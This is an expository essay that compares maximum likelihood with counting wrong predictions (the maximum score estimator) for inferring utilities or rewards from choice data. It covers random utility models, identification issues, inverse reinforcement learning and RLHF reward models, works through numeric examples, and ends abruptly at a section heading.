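# Learning human values from choices: maximum likelihood compared with counting wrong predictions

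## How values are inferred from choices, and two ways to score a fit

Preference learning means inferring what people value from what they choose. Psychologists and economists have done it since the 1920s, and AI developers now do it on a large scale. They start with choice data, which record the option a person chose from those on offer, usually a pair. From these data they estimate a utility for each option, a number that represents how much the person values it. Machine-learning researchers call this number a reward.

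An analyst can't observe utilities directly, so they must be inferred from choices. The analyst picks a set of candidate utilities (the reward class), compares each candidate with the recorded choices, and keeps the one that fits best. The best fit can be defined as the candidate that makes the observed choices most probable under the model (maximum likelihood), or as the one that predicts the fewest of them wrongly. With plentiful data and a correct model, the two criteria often select the same utility, but they can select different ones when there are as few as six choices.

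In his lecture slides *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo distinguishes revealed preferences, which analysts infer from real decisions, from stated preferences, which they collect by asking people to choose between options in an experiment. Real decisions are usually better evidence, since people may respond poorly to hypothetical questions, but they may not include the options an analyst cares about, which is why experiments are useful. Comparisons of AI systems' answers have the same form as these experiments. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), two systems were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the human judge preferred that answer. The comparison records the question, both answers and the winner, but not how much better the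 winner was.

### From utilities to probabilities

If people always chose the option they valued more, every choice would put a bound on a value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a pricing method that works this way. A customer who buys at 80 dollars would also buy at any lower price, and one who refuses at 120 would also refuse at any higher price. A few such answers confine the customer's valuation to an interval. But people contradict themselves. They accept an offer one day and turn down a better one the next, and then no single valuation satisfies all the bounds.

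The standard remedy is the random utility model, in which a person chooses the option with the highest utility plus a random error. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces it to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927 to explain how people compare stimuli. Write u(A) and u(B) for the utilities of two options and e(A) and e(B) for the errors. The person picks A when

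u(A) + e(A) > u(B) + e(B),

which is the same as saying that e(B) − e(A) is smaller than u(A) − u(B). The probability of picking A therefore depends only on the difference in utility:

P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B)).

The curve F, called the link function, turns a difference in utility into a probability of choice. Its shape depends on what the analyst assumes about the errors. Normally distributed errors give the probit model. McFadden also lists the logistic curve, a curve derived from the Cauchy distribution (which allows for far more extreme errors), and a straight line cut off at zero and one.

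The logistic curve is the popular choice, and for pairs it gives the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

Equal utilities give a probability of one half. A utility difference of 1 gives 73 percent, 2 gives 88 percent and 3 gives 95 percent. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the formula follows from the random utility model if the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The difference between two such draws follows the logistic curve exactly.

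The formula does not specify what the random error represents. McFadden points out that two different interpretations lead to the same mathematics. In one, a single person's utilities vary from occasion to occasion. In the other, each person's utilities are fixed but differ from other people's, and the analyst draws a new person for each question. An analyst who sees only the pooled choices, one per person, cannot tell whether the variation comes from changes within each person or differences between people.

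### Where such fits are used

Economists use these models to forecast behaviour as well as to measure values. McFadden predicted demand for the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, the rail network around San Francisco, before it was built, and marketers have used similar models to forecast sales of products that are expensive to make. In inverse reinforcement learning, the data are a person's sequence of actions rather than single comparisons, and the analyst looks for a reward that would explain the whole sequence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known current use. Engineers fit a reward to human comparisons of a language model's answers, then train the language model to score well on that reward. According to Liu and colleagues, the reward model is often itself a language model, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Rawat traces a line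 of descent from McFadden's logit models of the 1970s through econometric models of forward-looking decisions to inverse reinforcement learning and the methods now used to train chatbots.

### Two scores for the same fit

The log-likelihood is the more common score. It is the sum, over all records, of the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the choice the person actually made. Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that maximize this sum. Since logarithms of probabilities are never positive, it is easier to flip the sign and treat each one as a penalty. The penalty is 0 for a choice the model assigned probability 1, 0.69 for probability one half, and 2.30 for probability one tenth.

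The error count is simpler. The fitted utility predicts that a person will choose the option with the higher utility, and the score is the number of observed choices it predicts wrongly. Each wrong prediction counts as one, however large the difference in utility between the options. Machine-learning researchers call this score the 0-1 loss, and the econometrician Charles Manski based his 1975 maximum score estimator on it.

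RLHF uses both scores. Engineers usually fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, then evaluate it by accuracy, the share of comparisons it predicts correctly, which is equivalent to counting wrong predictions. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* calls that accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because the aim is good behaviour from the language model that trains on the reward.

### Six offers for an hour of work

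Suppose an employer asks a worker six times to work an extra hour, offering a different amount each time. The worker accepts at 20, 30 and 40 dollars and refuses at 10, 15 and 25. Let w be the value in dollars that the worker places on the hour. A consistent worker would accept any offer above w and refuse any offer below it. No value of w fits these answers, because accepting 20 dollars implies that w is below 20, and refusing 25 implies that w is above 25.

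The error count is lowest, at one, in two separate intervals of w. Between 15 and 20, the only wrong prediction is the refusal at 25, and between 25 and 30, it is the acceptance at 20. Between 20 and 25, both predictions are wrong, so the count is two. It is also two between 10 and 15 and between 30 and 40, and three below 10 or above 40. Counting errors therefore gives no reason to prefer 15 to 20 over 25 to 30.

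For the likelihood, the analyst needs a link function. The logistic one gives

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(p − w)/s)),

where s is the size of the worker's errors in dollars. A small s describes a worker who almost always accepts above w and refuses below it, a large s one who is close to tossing a coin. Maximising the likelihood over both parameters gives w of about 22.7 and s of about 4.3. That value of w sits inside the gap between the two intervals, where the error count is two. The likelihood fit has settled on a value that predicts more of the worker's choices wrongly than it needed to.

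The table breaks down the loss by offer, comparing the maximum likelihood fit with the midpoints of the two intervals. Both use s = 4.3. The totals are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Offer and response | Cost at w = 17.5 | Cost at w = 22.7 | Cost at w = 27.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, refused | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 15, refused | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 20, accepted | 0.44 | 1.06 (wrong) | 1.91 (wrong) |
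| 25, refused | 1.91 (wrong) | 1.00 (wrong) | 0.44 |
| 30, accepted | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 40, accepted | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Total cost | 3.01 | 2.44 | 2.92 |
| Wrong predictions | 1 | 2 | 1 |

At w = 17.5 the model gets one choice wrong, the refusal at 25, by 7.50 dollars, which adds 1.91 to the negative log-likelihood. At w = 22.7 it gets two choices wrong, by 2.70 and 2.30 dollars, and each adds about 1. The likelihood penalises a wrong prediction by its margin, so the two narrow misses together add about as much as the wide one.

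The wrong predictions have a slightly larger total penalty at w = 22.7 than at w = 17.5 (2.05 against 1.91), but maximum likelihood still favours w = 22.7 because it also penalises correct predictions, by less as the margin grows. At w = 17.5 the refusal at 15 and the acceptance at 20 are only just predicted correctly, and the penalties for all the correct predictions add up to 1.11. At w = 22.7 they add up to 0.39. In general, the penalty for a wrong prediction with margin m is log(1 + exp(m/s)), which grows almost linearly when m is large, while the penalty for a correct one is log(1 + exp(−m/s)), which falls towards zero. The error count gives every wrong prediction a penalty of one and every correct prediction a penalty of zero, whatever the margin.

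The two scores respond differently if the worker refuses 29 dollars instead of 25. When we count wrong predictions, values of w between 15 and 20 still fit best, with one error, but the upper interval of best fits shrinks to between 29 and 30. Under maximum likelihood, the more surprising refusal raises the estimate of w, the value of the hour, to about 23.8. It also raises s from 4.3 to about 6.4, which makes the worker look more erratic.

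Also, the logistic fit can estimate s only if some of the worker's choices contradict each other. If the worker had refused 20 and accepted 25, any w between those two prices would predict all six choices correctly. The likelihood would then keep rising as s shrank towards zero, without ever reaching a maximum.

### What unlimited data would settle

The two scores disagree on six offers, but they might not on six million. Econometricians separate two problems here, identification and estimation. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, describes identification as whether we could determine an unknown quantity if we knew the whole population the data come from. Estimation is the problem of getting close to that quantity with a finite sample. Identification comes first, because a sample can't determine a quantity that the whole population leaves undetermined.

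If the employer repeated the offers endlessly at every price, and the worker's habits stayed the same, the analyst would learn the acceptance rate at each price. If the logistic model is true, these rates would determine both w, the price the worker accepts half the time, and s, the extra amount that raises acceptance to 73 percent. Minimizing the error count would give the same w, because the fewest errors come from predicting the more common response at each price, and that response switches at w. So if the logistic model is right, the two methods differ on the six offers only because the sample is small.

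A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters can match the process that produced the data. Under misspecification, the two scores can favour different fits however much data is collected. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows what maximum likelihood recovers in each case. If some Bradley-Terry model within the reward class matches the true choice probabilities, maximum likelihood recovers those probabilities for every pair that appears in the data. If none does, it gives the closest model in that class, with closeness averaged over pairs and weighted towards those compared more often. The result therefore depends partly on which pairs the analyst asked people to compare.

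A simulation by Rawat separates estimation error from misspecification. The simulated worker values both wages and amenities such as a short commute, and the learner receives only the worker's choices between pairs of career histories. When the learner's model had the right form, with one unknown weight, 25 comparisons were enough to produce a job-search policy worth 99.9 percent of the best possible one. A flexible neural network needed 5,000 comparisons to overcome its estimation error and do as well. A third model was misspecified because it treated all jobs as having average amenities, and it stayed at about 91 percent however many comparisons it received.

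Even when the model is correct, choices cannot reveal some quantities, such as the zero point of the utility scale. Adding 10 to every utility leaves the differences between them unchanged, so every choice probability in the Bradley-Terry model also stays the same. If each comparison is made within one context, such as between two answers to the same question, the analyst can even add a different constant in each context without changing the probabilities. Rawat illustrates this with an engine whose owner may keep or replace it. The recovered rewards were 0.76 too low when mileage was low and 0.10 too high when mileage was high, yet they implied exactly the same preferences as the true rewards.

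Choices also leave the unit of utility undetermined. *Scalable Bayesian estimation in the multinomial probit model* (2020) explains that, with normally distributed errors, multiplying all the utilities, errors included, by the same positive number leaves every choice unchanged. *Nested logit* (2026) shows the same for a family of logistic models, where the data determine only the product of a scale factor and the coefficients. In the six-offer example, the data determine the expression (p − w)/s, which is roughly 0.23p − 5.3. Reading it in dollars was a choice of unit. Transport researchers routinely use money as the unit, and *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* (2018) notes that once the coefficient on cost is set to one, the other coefficients become amounts a traveller would pay.

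Most options have no price attached, and for these the two scores differ in how tightly they constrain the utilities. Suppose three films have utilities 0, 1 and 2. Changing the 2 to 50 leaves the error count the same, because it depends only on the order. In the Bradley-Terry model, the same change raises the chance of choosing the third film over the second from 73 percent to near certainty. The error count therefore gives only ordinal information (which option is better), while maximum likelihood also gives cardinal information (by how much), which it derives from choice frequencies using an assumed link function.

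The main dispute is whether to trust that extra information. Defenders of maximum likelihood argue that how often people choose one thing over another is evidence of how much more they value it, and that a method that ignores margins discards this evidence. Defenders of the error count reply that the margins are only as reliable as the assumed link function, so it is safer to rely on which option won. Others argue that neither score can separate what people value from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, so both need a model of human error before their results can be used to infer values.

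## The case for maximum likelihood

Defenders of maximum likelihood treat inconsistent choices as information about how strong a preference is. Suppose a worker agrees to work an extra hour six times in ten for 20 dollars and nine times in ten for 25 dollars. The worker usually prefers either sum to the free hour, but the rates also show that the preference is stronger at 25 dollars. Under a random utility model, such rates measure how far apart the utilities of accepting and refusing are.

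In economics, the case for maximum likelihood begins with the conditional logit model, which McFadden set out in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) and published in 1974. Each option has measurable features, such as a journey's cost and duration, and its utility is a weighted sum of them. If the errors in utility follow a Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing option j is exp(u(j)) divided by the sum of exp(u) over all the options. For two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The analyst estimates the weights by maximum likelihood. Because the weights apply to features rather than particular options, the analyst can also use them to forecast choices of options that nobody has yet been offered.

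*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the idea from single choices to sequences. Rust extended McFadden's model in 1987 to people who look ahead, and computer scientists working on inverse reinforcement learning later reached nearly the same mathematics. Their early methods looked for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beat every alternative by a wide margin. Critics objected that this assumes the demonstration is clearly the best option, when real demonstrations are noisy, sometimes poor, and dependent on things the analyst's features leave out. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed a probability distribution over decisions instead, developed on driving data that the paper called "inherently noisy and imperfect".

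RLHF reward models apply the same method to text. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, a language model turns each question and answer into a list of numbers (4,096 of them for Meta's LLaMA 7B), and the reward is a weighted sum of that list. Fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' lists. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, drops the separate reward model but still maximises the likelihood. Zeng and colleagues show that it rewrites the reward difference in terms of how much more probable each answer has become since training began, and puts this into the same Bradley-Terry formula.

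### Matching observed and predicted frequencies

A short derivation shows what a maximum likelihood fit does to the data. Let the utility of an option be θ·φ, where φ is its list of features and θ the list of weights. For comparison i, let d(i) be the features of option A minus those of option B, let y(i) be 1 if the person chose A and 0 if not, and let p(i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·d(i))) be the predicted probability of A. The log-likelihood is

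L(θ) = Σ [ y(i) log p(i) + (1 − y(i)) log(1 − p(i)) ].

The derivative of p(i) with respect to θ is p(i)(1 − p(i)) d(i). Substituting it, the two terms collapse into (y(i) − p(i)) d(i). At the maximum the sum of these is zero, so

Σ y(i) d(i) = Σ p(i) d(i).

The left side adds up the choices people made and the right side adds up the choices expected under the model, both weighted by the feature differences. If every option has its own utility, the condition is simply that each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

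The six-offer example gives a quick check. Accepting an offer of p dollars earns the worker p dollars and takes one hour, so the features are dollars and hours. At the maximum likelihood fit, the predicted chances of acceptance are 0.05, 0.14, 0.35, 0.63, 0.85 and 0.98. They add up to 3, the number of hours the worker agreed to work. Multiplied by the dollars offered, they add up to 90 dollars, the sum of the three accepted offers. Because the fit matches the worker's total hours and earnings, it can make two wrong predictions where one was possible.

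The matching holds in the sample even when the model is misspecified, because it follows from the definition of the maximum. An economist who wants to know how many commuters will take the train can accept wrong guesses about individual commuters if the totals are right. However, the exact form above depends on the logistic curve. Other link functions give conditions that weight some comparisons more than others.

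Ziebart and colleagues derived the same equation from a different starting point. They required the model's expected features to match those of the demonstrations, so that if drivers cover a certain distance on motorways, the model does too on average. Many distributions over routes satisfy that requirement. To avoid assuming more structure than is needed to match the averages, they chose the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly probability is spread. The solution has the logit form, and when rewards are weighted sums of features, its weights are the ones that maximise the likelihood.

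Maximum entropy only partly answers the complaint that nobody has ever observed a Gumbel error. It justifies the logit formula as a cautious summary of certain averages, but the analyst still has to choose which features to average. It also doesn't explain why people behave inconsistently. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that an agent with Gumbel-distributed utility shocks and an agent that values randomness for its own sake follow the same choice probabilities, so nobody could tell them apart from a record of their actions.

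### What the method offers in practice

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the log-likelihood is concave, because its curvature in any direction v is −Σ p(i)(1 − p(i))(v·d(i))², which is never positive. It therefore has no false peaks, and a computer that keeps moving uphill will reach the maximum if one exists. The error count for the six offers, by contrast, has two separate intervals of best fits. In RLHF, engineers usually train a whole neural network instead of a weighted sum, and the log-likelihood is then no longer concave. It still has a slope to follow, but training can stop at a fit that is not the best.

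The estimates also improve at a predictable rate. Suppose people compare the same two options n times and choose A with probability p. The estimated utility difference is the logarithm of the observed odds, and its standard error is roughly 1/√(n p(1 − p)), so halving the error takes four times the data. With a true difference of 1, a hundred comparisons give a standard error of 0.23 and ten thousand give 0.023. Rawat and Rust note that the usual efficiency results also hold for sequences of actions, because the likelihood varies smoothly with the parameters. If the model is correct, no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. The formula also helps in choosing which comparisons to collect. Measuring a difference of 3 as precisely as a difference of 1 takes more than four times as many comparisons, because a choice that almost always goes one way reveals little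 about the size of the difference.

A model fitted by maximum likelihood outputs probabilities, which forecasters need. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the held-out routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and that a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. These good results are evidence about prediction, but a model can predict a driver's route and still be wrong about what the driver values in it.

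Cardinal information matters most when weighing one person's gain against another's loss, or a likely small benefit against an unlikely large one. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Denmark's very high tax on new cars. The tax had varied too little for analysts to extrapolate from past changes, so Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences and simulated a lower car tax with a higher tax on petrol. In the simulation, most citizens were better off, revenue rose and carbon emissions fell. The welfare figures could not have been calculated from an ordinal ranking of cars. They are still predictions of the model, since Denmark had not tried the policy.

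Margins matter in RLHF for a related reason. Engineers train the language model to earn a high reward without straying too far from a reference model. In the solution Zeng and colleagues give, the probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(r/b), where r is the reward and b sets how strongly straying is penalized. Suppose the reference model considers two answers equally likely and b is 1. If their rewards differ by 1, the trained model gives the better answer 73 percent of the time. If they differ by 3, it does so 95 percent of the time. Two reward functions that rank the answers identically can therefore produce chatbots that behave quite differently.

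Economists soon criticized the conditional logit model itself. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, attributed its popularity to computational simplicity and called one of its properties, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". This property means that the odds between two options never depend on which other options are available. In the textbook example, half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the model predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, although one would expect the drivers to keep driving and the bus passengers to split between the two buses.

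Wise and Hausman responded by building a richer random utility model that drops this restriction. The standard defence of maximum likelihood is likewise to replace a wrong error model and keep the principle. This is reasonable when the fault would show up in the data, as it would in market shares after the blue bus arrived. But the claim to measure values, rather than just predict choices, always depends on the assumptions about utilities and errors. McFadden himself warned that analysts could use, or misuse, logit models "without reference to choice theoretic foundations".

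### What comparisons of pairs identify

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, unlimited comparisons of A and B reveal the odds that A is chosen over B, and the logarithm of those odds equals (u(A) − u(B))/s, where s is the scale of the errors. The data therefore determine differences in utility as multiples of s, but do not determine the zero point or unit of utility.

The differences are also limited to options linked by comparisons, either directly or through a chain. Suppose people choose film A over film B 73 percent of the time and film B over film C 88 percent of the time. The differences are 1 and 2, so A exceeds C by 3 and should win 95 percent of the time, even if nobody has ever compared the two. This prediction depends heavily on the assumption that differences add up along a chain, which the analyst can test by asking people to choose between A and C.

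Suppose the data cover a hundred films and a hundred meals, but nobody compared a film with a meal. Each group then has its own free constant, so we cannot tell from the data whether people value a particular film more than a particular meal, however many comparisons the data contain.

Shared features can bridge such a gap. If price affects both films and meals, a weight on price learned from films also applies to meals, provided people care about money equally in both settings. For weighted sums of features, the curvature formula shows that the data identify the weights exactly when no direction v has v·d(i) = 0 in every comparison. For example, if both answers in every pair have the same length, no amount of data will reveal whether the judges like long answers.

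### What sequences of actions identify

Sequences are harder, because a person may take an unpleasant action for the sake of what comes later. Let s now stand for the state a person is in, a for the action taken and s′ for the state that follows. Let β, between 0 and 1, be the discount factor, the weight on the next period relative to the present one. With the noise scale set to one, the standard model is

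Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)),

and the probability of action a in state s is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Here r is the immediate reward, Q adds the discounted value of the future, and the sum runs over the actions available in s. Only differences in Q between actions in the same state affect behaviour.

Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

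r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)].

The new reward implies the same behaviour. It adds Φ(s) in the current state and subtracts the discounted value of Φ(s′) for the next state. Over a whole sequence, each subtraction cancels the addition in the next state, leaving only the first Φ(s), which no action can change. Kang attributes the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), with a version for inverse reinforcement learning by Cao and colleagues (2021). These works also prove the converse, that two rewards implying the same behaviour must differ in this way. If the transition probabilities and β are known, choices therefore identify the reward up to Φ, which is called a state-dependent potential.

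Imagine a worker who is either rested or tired and can work or rest each day. Working leaves the worker tired, and resting leaves the worker rested. The discount factor is 0.9. The shifted reward in the table uses a potential of 0 for the rested state and 10 for the tired state.

| State | Action | Next state | Original reward | Shifted reward | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | Work | Tired | 3 | −6 | −0.16 |
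| Rested | Rest | Rested | 0 | 0 | −1.94 |
| Tired | Work | Tired | 1 | 2 | −0.81 |
| Tired | Rest | Rested | 0 | 10 | −0.59 |

Under all three rewards the worker works 86 percent of the time when rested and 45 percent when tired. The original reward describes someone who enjoys work, especially when rested. The shifted reward describes someone who hates working when rested but does it anyway to get tired, because they love resting when tired. The reward in the last column is the logarithm of each action's probability. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that this is always one of the rewards that fit.

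Under all three rewards, one plan is still better than another by the same amount, as long as the consequences of actions stay the same. This is because a potential adds the same amount to the total discounted reward of every plan from a given starting state. Van der Laan and colleagues build their statistical method on this fact.

The three rewards stop giving the same predictions when the consequences of actions change. Suppose lighter equipment lets a rested worker work and stay rested. Both actions now lead to the same state, so only the immediate rewards affect the choice. The original reward predicts that a rested worker will work 95 percent of the time, the shifted reward predicts 0.2 percent, and the log-probability reward predicts 86 percent. No amount of data from before the change could show which prediction is right.

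Economists usually fix the potential by assuming they know the reward of one action in every state. If resting is worth zero in both states, only the original reward remains. Kang calls this assumption a normalisation, not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that it does not worsen the fit, since some reward of this form reproduces any behaviour the model allows. But the warning from Rawat and Rust matters more for anyone who wants to learn values. If resting when tired is really worth 10, the assumption leads to a forecast of 95 percent when the true figure is 0.2 percent.

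The assumption is easier to defend in some settings. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction that assumes readers get zero reward once they stop reading, which is at least plausible. Data from a second environment would be better than relying on the assumption. Cao and colleagues proved that observing the same agent under two sufficiently different sets of consequences identifies the reward up to a constant. In the example, a few weeks of data with the lighter equipment would distinguish the three rewards.

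### When the choices never conflict

Maximum likelihood uses people's inconsistency to set its unit of measurement, so it has a problem when their choices are consistent. In the consistent version of the six offers, the worker refuses 20 dollars and accepts 25. Let s again be the size of the errors in dollars. With w, the value of the hour, at 22.50, the total penalty is 0.55 when s is 2 dollars, 0.16 when s is 1 dollar and 0.01 when s is 50 cents. The penalty keeps falling as s approaches zero, and utility differences in units of noise grow without limit, so no finite scale maximises the likelihood.

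This happens because the matching condition cannot be met. The worker accepted every offer of 25 dollars or more and none of the lower ones. Matching that record would require probabilities of exactly one and zero, which the logistic curve never reaches. Similarly, in a Bradley-Terry model, the estimated utility of an option that wins all its comparisons grows without bound.

The estimate of w is better behaved, but its precision is misleading. As s shrinks, the refusal at 20 and the acceptance at 25 dominate the penalty, and the best w for each s approaches the midpoint, 22.50. Yet the penalty also falls to zero with w fixed at 21 or at 24. The data support every value between 20 and 25 equally well, which is also the result of counting wrong predictions. The midpoint is just the value farthest from the nearest refusal and the nearest acceptance, so the likelihood method here chooses by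 margin, the principle that its proponents in inverse reinforcement learning set out to replace.

The same problem can arise with large reward models even when human judges are inconsistent. If each pair of answers appears in the data only once, a flexible enough model can give the chosen answer in every pair the higher reward. The likelihood then keeps rising as long as training widens the gaps between the chosen and rejected answers' rewards.

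The usual reply is regularisation, which means subtracting a penalty for extreme parameters from the log-likelihood so that a finite maximum exists. One common penalty is (λ/2)(1/s)², where the analyst chooses λ. For the six consistent answers, w stays within 10 cents of 22.50 at all three settings below, but the estimated noise varies between them.

| Penalty weight λ | Estimated s | Estimated chance of accepting 25 dollars |
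|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.17 dollars | 68% |
| 1 | 1.35 dollars | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0.71 dollars | 97% |

The answers are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from λ. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior belief about how large utility differences tend to be relative to the noise. That belief may be sensible, perhaps drawn from other workers, but it doesn't come from this worker's answers. Rawat and Rust describe a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning with an explicit prior. Its inventors showed that the original margin method amounts to assuming a prior that favours rewards with few non-zero entries.

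When choices do conflict, more data weakens the influence of a fixed penalty, because the log-likelihood grows with the number of choices and the penalty does not. But more data doesn't weaken the penalty's influence on quantities the choices leave unidentified. If the analyst penalises the squared utilities of the hundred films and hundred meals, the best fit gives each group an average of zero. The resulting ranking of all two hundred items treats the average film as worth exactly as much as the average meal. A million more comparisons within each group would not change that equality, and testing it requires asking people to choose between a film and a meal.

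## The case for counting wrong predictions

Maximum likelihood can turn choice rates into utility differences only if the analyst knows the link function. Usually nobody knows it, so the analyst picks the logistic function because it is convenient. In 1975, Charles Manski introduced the maximum score estimator, which estimates utilities without choosing a link function. He gave a partial proof that it works and completed the proof in 1985.

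Manski and Thompson (1985), in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*, set out the method. Let d(i) again be the features of option A minus those of option B in comparison i, and θ the list of weights. Let y(i) be 1 if the person chose A and −1 if the person chose B. The estimator picks the weights that maximise

S(θ) = (1/n) Σ y(i) sgn(θ·d(i)),

where sgn is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. A correct prediction adds 1/n to the score and a wrong one subtracts 1/n, so the highest score goes to the weights with the fewest wrong predictions.

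Manski's main assumption is that, for every pair, people choose the option with the higher utility more than half the time. In the random utility model, this means that the difference between the two errors has a median of zero whatever the options' features are. The errors can be large for some pairs and small for others, and their distribution can be skewed or symmetric. The Bradley-Terry and probit models satisfy the assumption, as do many other models.

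The proof starts with a single pair of options, A and B. If people choose A 60 percent of the time, a utility that ranks A higher is wrong 40 percent of the time and one that ranks B higher is wrong 60 percent, so predicting the more common choice gives fewer errors. Under Manski's assumption, the more common choice is always the better option. The true utility therefore makes the best prediction for every pair, and no other utility can have fewer expected errors. If p is the probability of choosing A, ranking the pair the wrong way round raises the expected share of errors on that pair by |2p − 1|, which is 0.2 here. As the data grow, each candidate's observed share of errors approaches its expected share, and the weights with the fewest errors approach the true weights, provided no other weights have an equally low expected share.

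The 1985 version also allows for a known bias towards one response. Suppose an indifferent worker refuses 70 percent of the time because refusing takes no effort. If the analyst gives a weight of 7 to each acceptance the model fails to predict and 3 to each refusal it fails to predict, the true utility again has the lowest expected weighted total. But the analyst has to learn the 70 percent figure from another source.

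### Noise that varies between choices

Manski and Thompson tested the estimator against a logistic maximum likelihood fit on simulated data. Their simulated person accepts or refuses an option with one feature, z, and the utility of accepting is 1 + z plus an error. They tried six kinds of error and samples of 25 to 400 choices, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

In one of the six, the errors grow exponentially with z, so choices become more erratic even as utility rises. With the paper's settings, the person accepts about 90 percent of the time when z is 0, 71 percent when z is 2 and 55 percent when z is 4. A logistic fit treats the falling acceptance rate as falling utility. When most values of z were high, it estimated that z makes the option slightly worse, and more data would not have corrected this. Counting wrong predictions converges on the right answer because the person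 still accepts more than half the time whenever accepting is better. The logistic fit's typical error was 1.1 to 5.2 times that of counting wrong predictions, and 1.5 to 9.4 times in a second experiment with strongly varying noise.

Maximum likelihood did better in the other four experiments, even when the errors in the choices weren't logistic. The error count's estimates were typically off by 1.2 to 2.0 times as much as the logistic fit's when the size of the choice errors was the same for every choice, and by 1.7 to 3.8 times as much when it varied only mildly. Heavy-tailed choice errors barely biased the logistic fit, and choice errors spread evenly over a range biased it moderately at most.

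These results narrow the objection to maximum likelihood. Using the wrong curve did little harm as long as one curve applied to all the choices. Maximum likelihood failed badly when some choices were much noisier than others, as might happen if judges find long technical answers harder to compare than short ones. Manski and Thompson recommend using both methods when in doubt, and discarding the likelihood estimates if the two sets of estimates differ markedly. They call their conclusions tentative because the experiments involved only a constant and one feature.

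### What the error count identifies

Doubling every weight changes no prediction, so an analyst who counts wrong predictions can learn the direction of the weights but not their length. In the six-offer example, the direction is enough to find w, the value of the hour in dollars, because w is the ratio between the weights on dollars and hours. The length would add only s, the size of the worker's errors.

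For linear utility, the direction also fixes how large one utility difference is relative to another. That cardinal information comes from assuming that utility is a weighted sum. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, notes that in much richer reward classes, such as those that let the analyst add a small bump to the utility, many functions that differ by more than scale give the same prediction for every pair, and so have the same error count. Kallus still sees value in training a language model this way, since the learned reward would at least rank the two answers in each pair the same way as the true one.

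Even the direction of linear weights is identified only if the options vary enough. Manski and Thompson give a sufficient condition: no feature is redundant, and at least one has positive probability density at every real value. Variation matters because two nearly identical sets of weights disagree only about pairs that are close to a tie. If no such pairs come up, no choice can distinguish the two. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), which applies the error count to reward models, uses a condition that requires variation only near zero. Feature differences must have positive density in every direction there, so that people sometimes compare nearly identical options.

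Suppose the employer endlessly repeats the same six offers of 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 40 dollars. The worker accepts 35 percent of the time at 20 dollars and 63 percent at 25. Every w between 20 and 25 then has the lowest possible expected error, and repeating the offers will never narrow the range. Maximum likelihood would give 22.7, but that estimate relies on the logistic curve to describe how the worker responds to prices between 20 and 25, which the employer never offers.

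Yes-or-no features have the same problem. Imagine judges who compare answers that differ only in whether they are accurate and whether they are polite. The judges usually prefer accurate answers to inaccurate ones, polite answers to rude ones, and an accurate but rude answer to a polite but inaccurate one. Any positive weights predict these majority preferences as long as the weight on accuracy is larger, whether it is 1 percent larger or a hundred times larger.

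Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2023), in *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, add that with discrete features, maximum score can return a larger set of weights than the data allow. For example, if the judges split evenly between the accurate but rude answer and the polite but inaccurate one, the two weights must be equal under Manski's assumption. But predicting either answer gives the same expected error, so any two positive weights minimize the expected number of errors.

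Every finite dataset is discrete in this sense, because it contains a limited number of distinct comparisons. *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (2019) notes that a finite sample can never satisfy the variation conditions that guarantee a single answer. The two separate intervals of best fits for the six offers are an ordinary result, and an analyst who reports only one number from either interval hides the other values that fit equally well.

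### How much more data it takes

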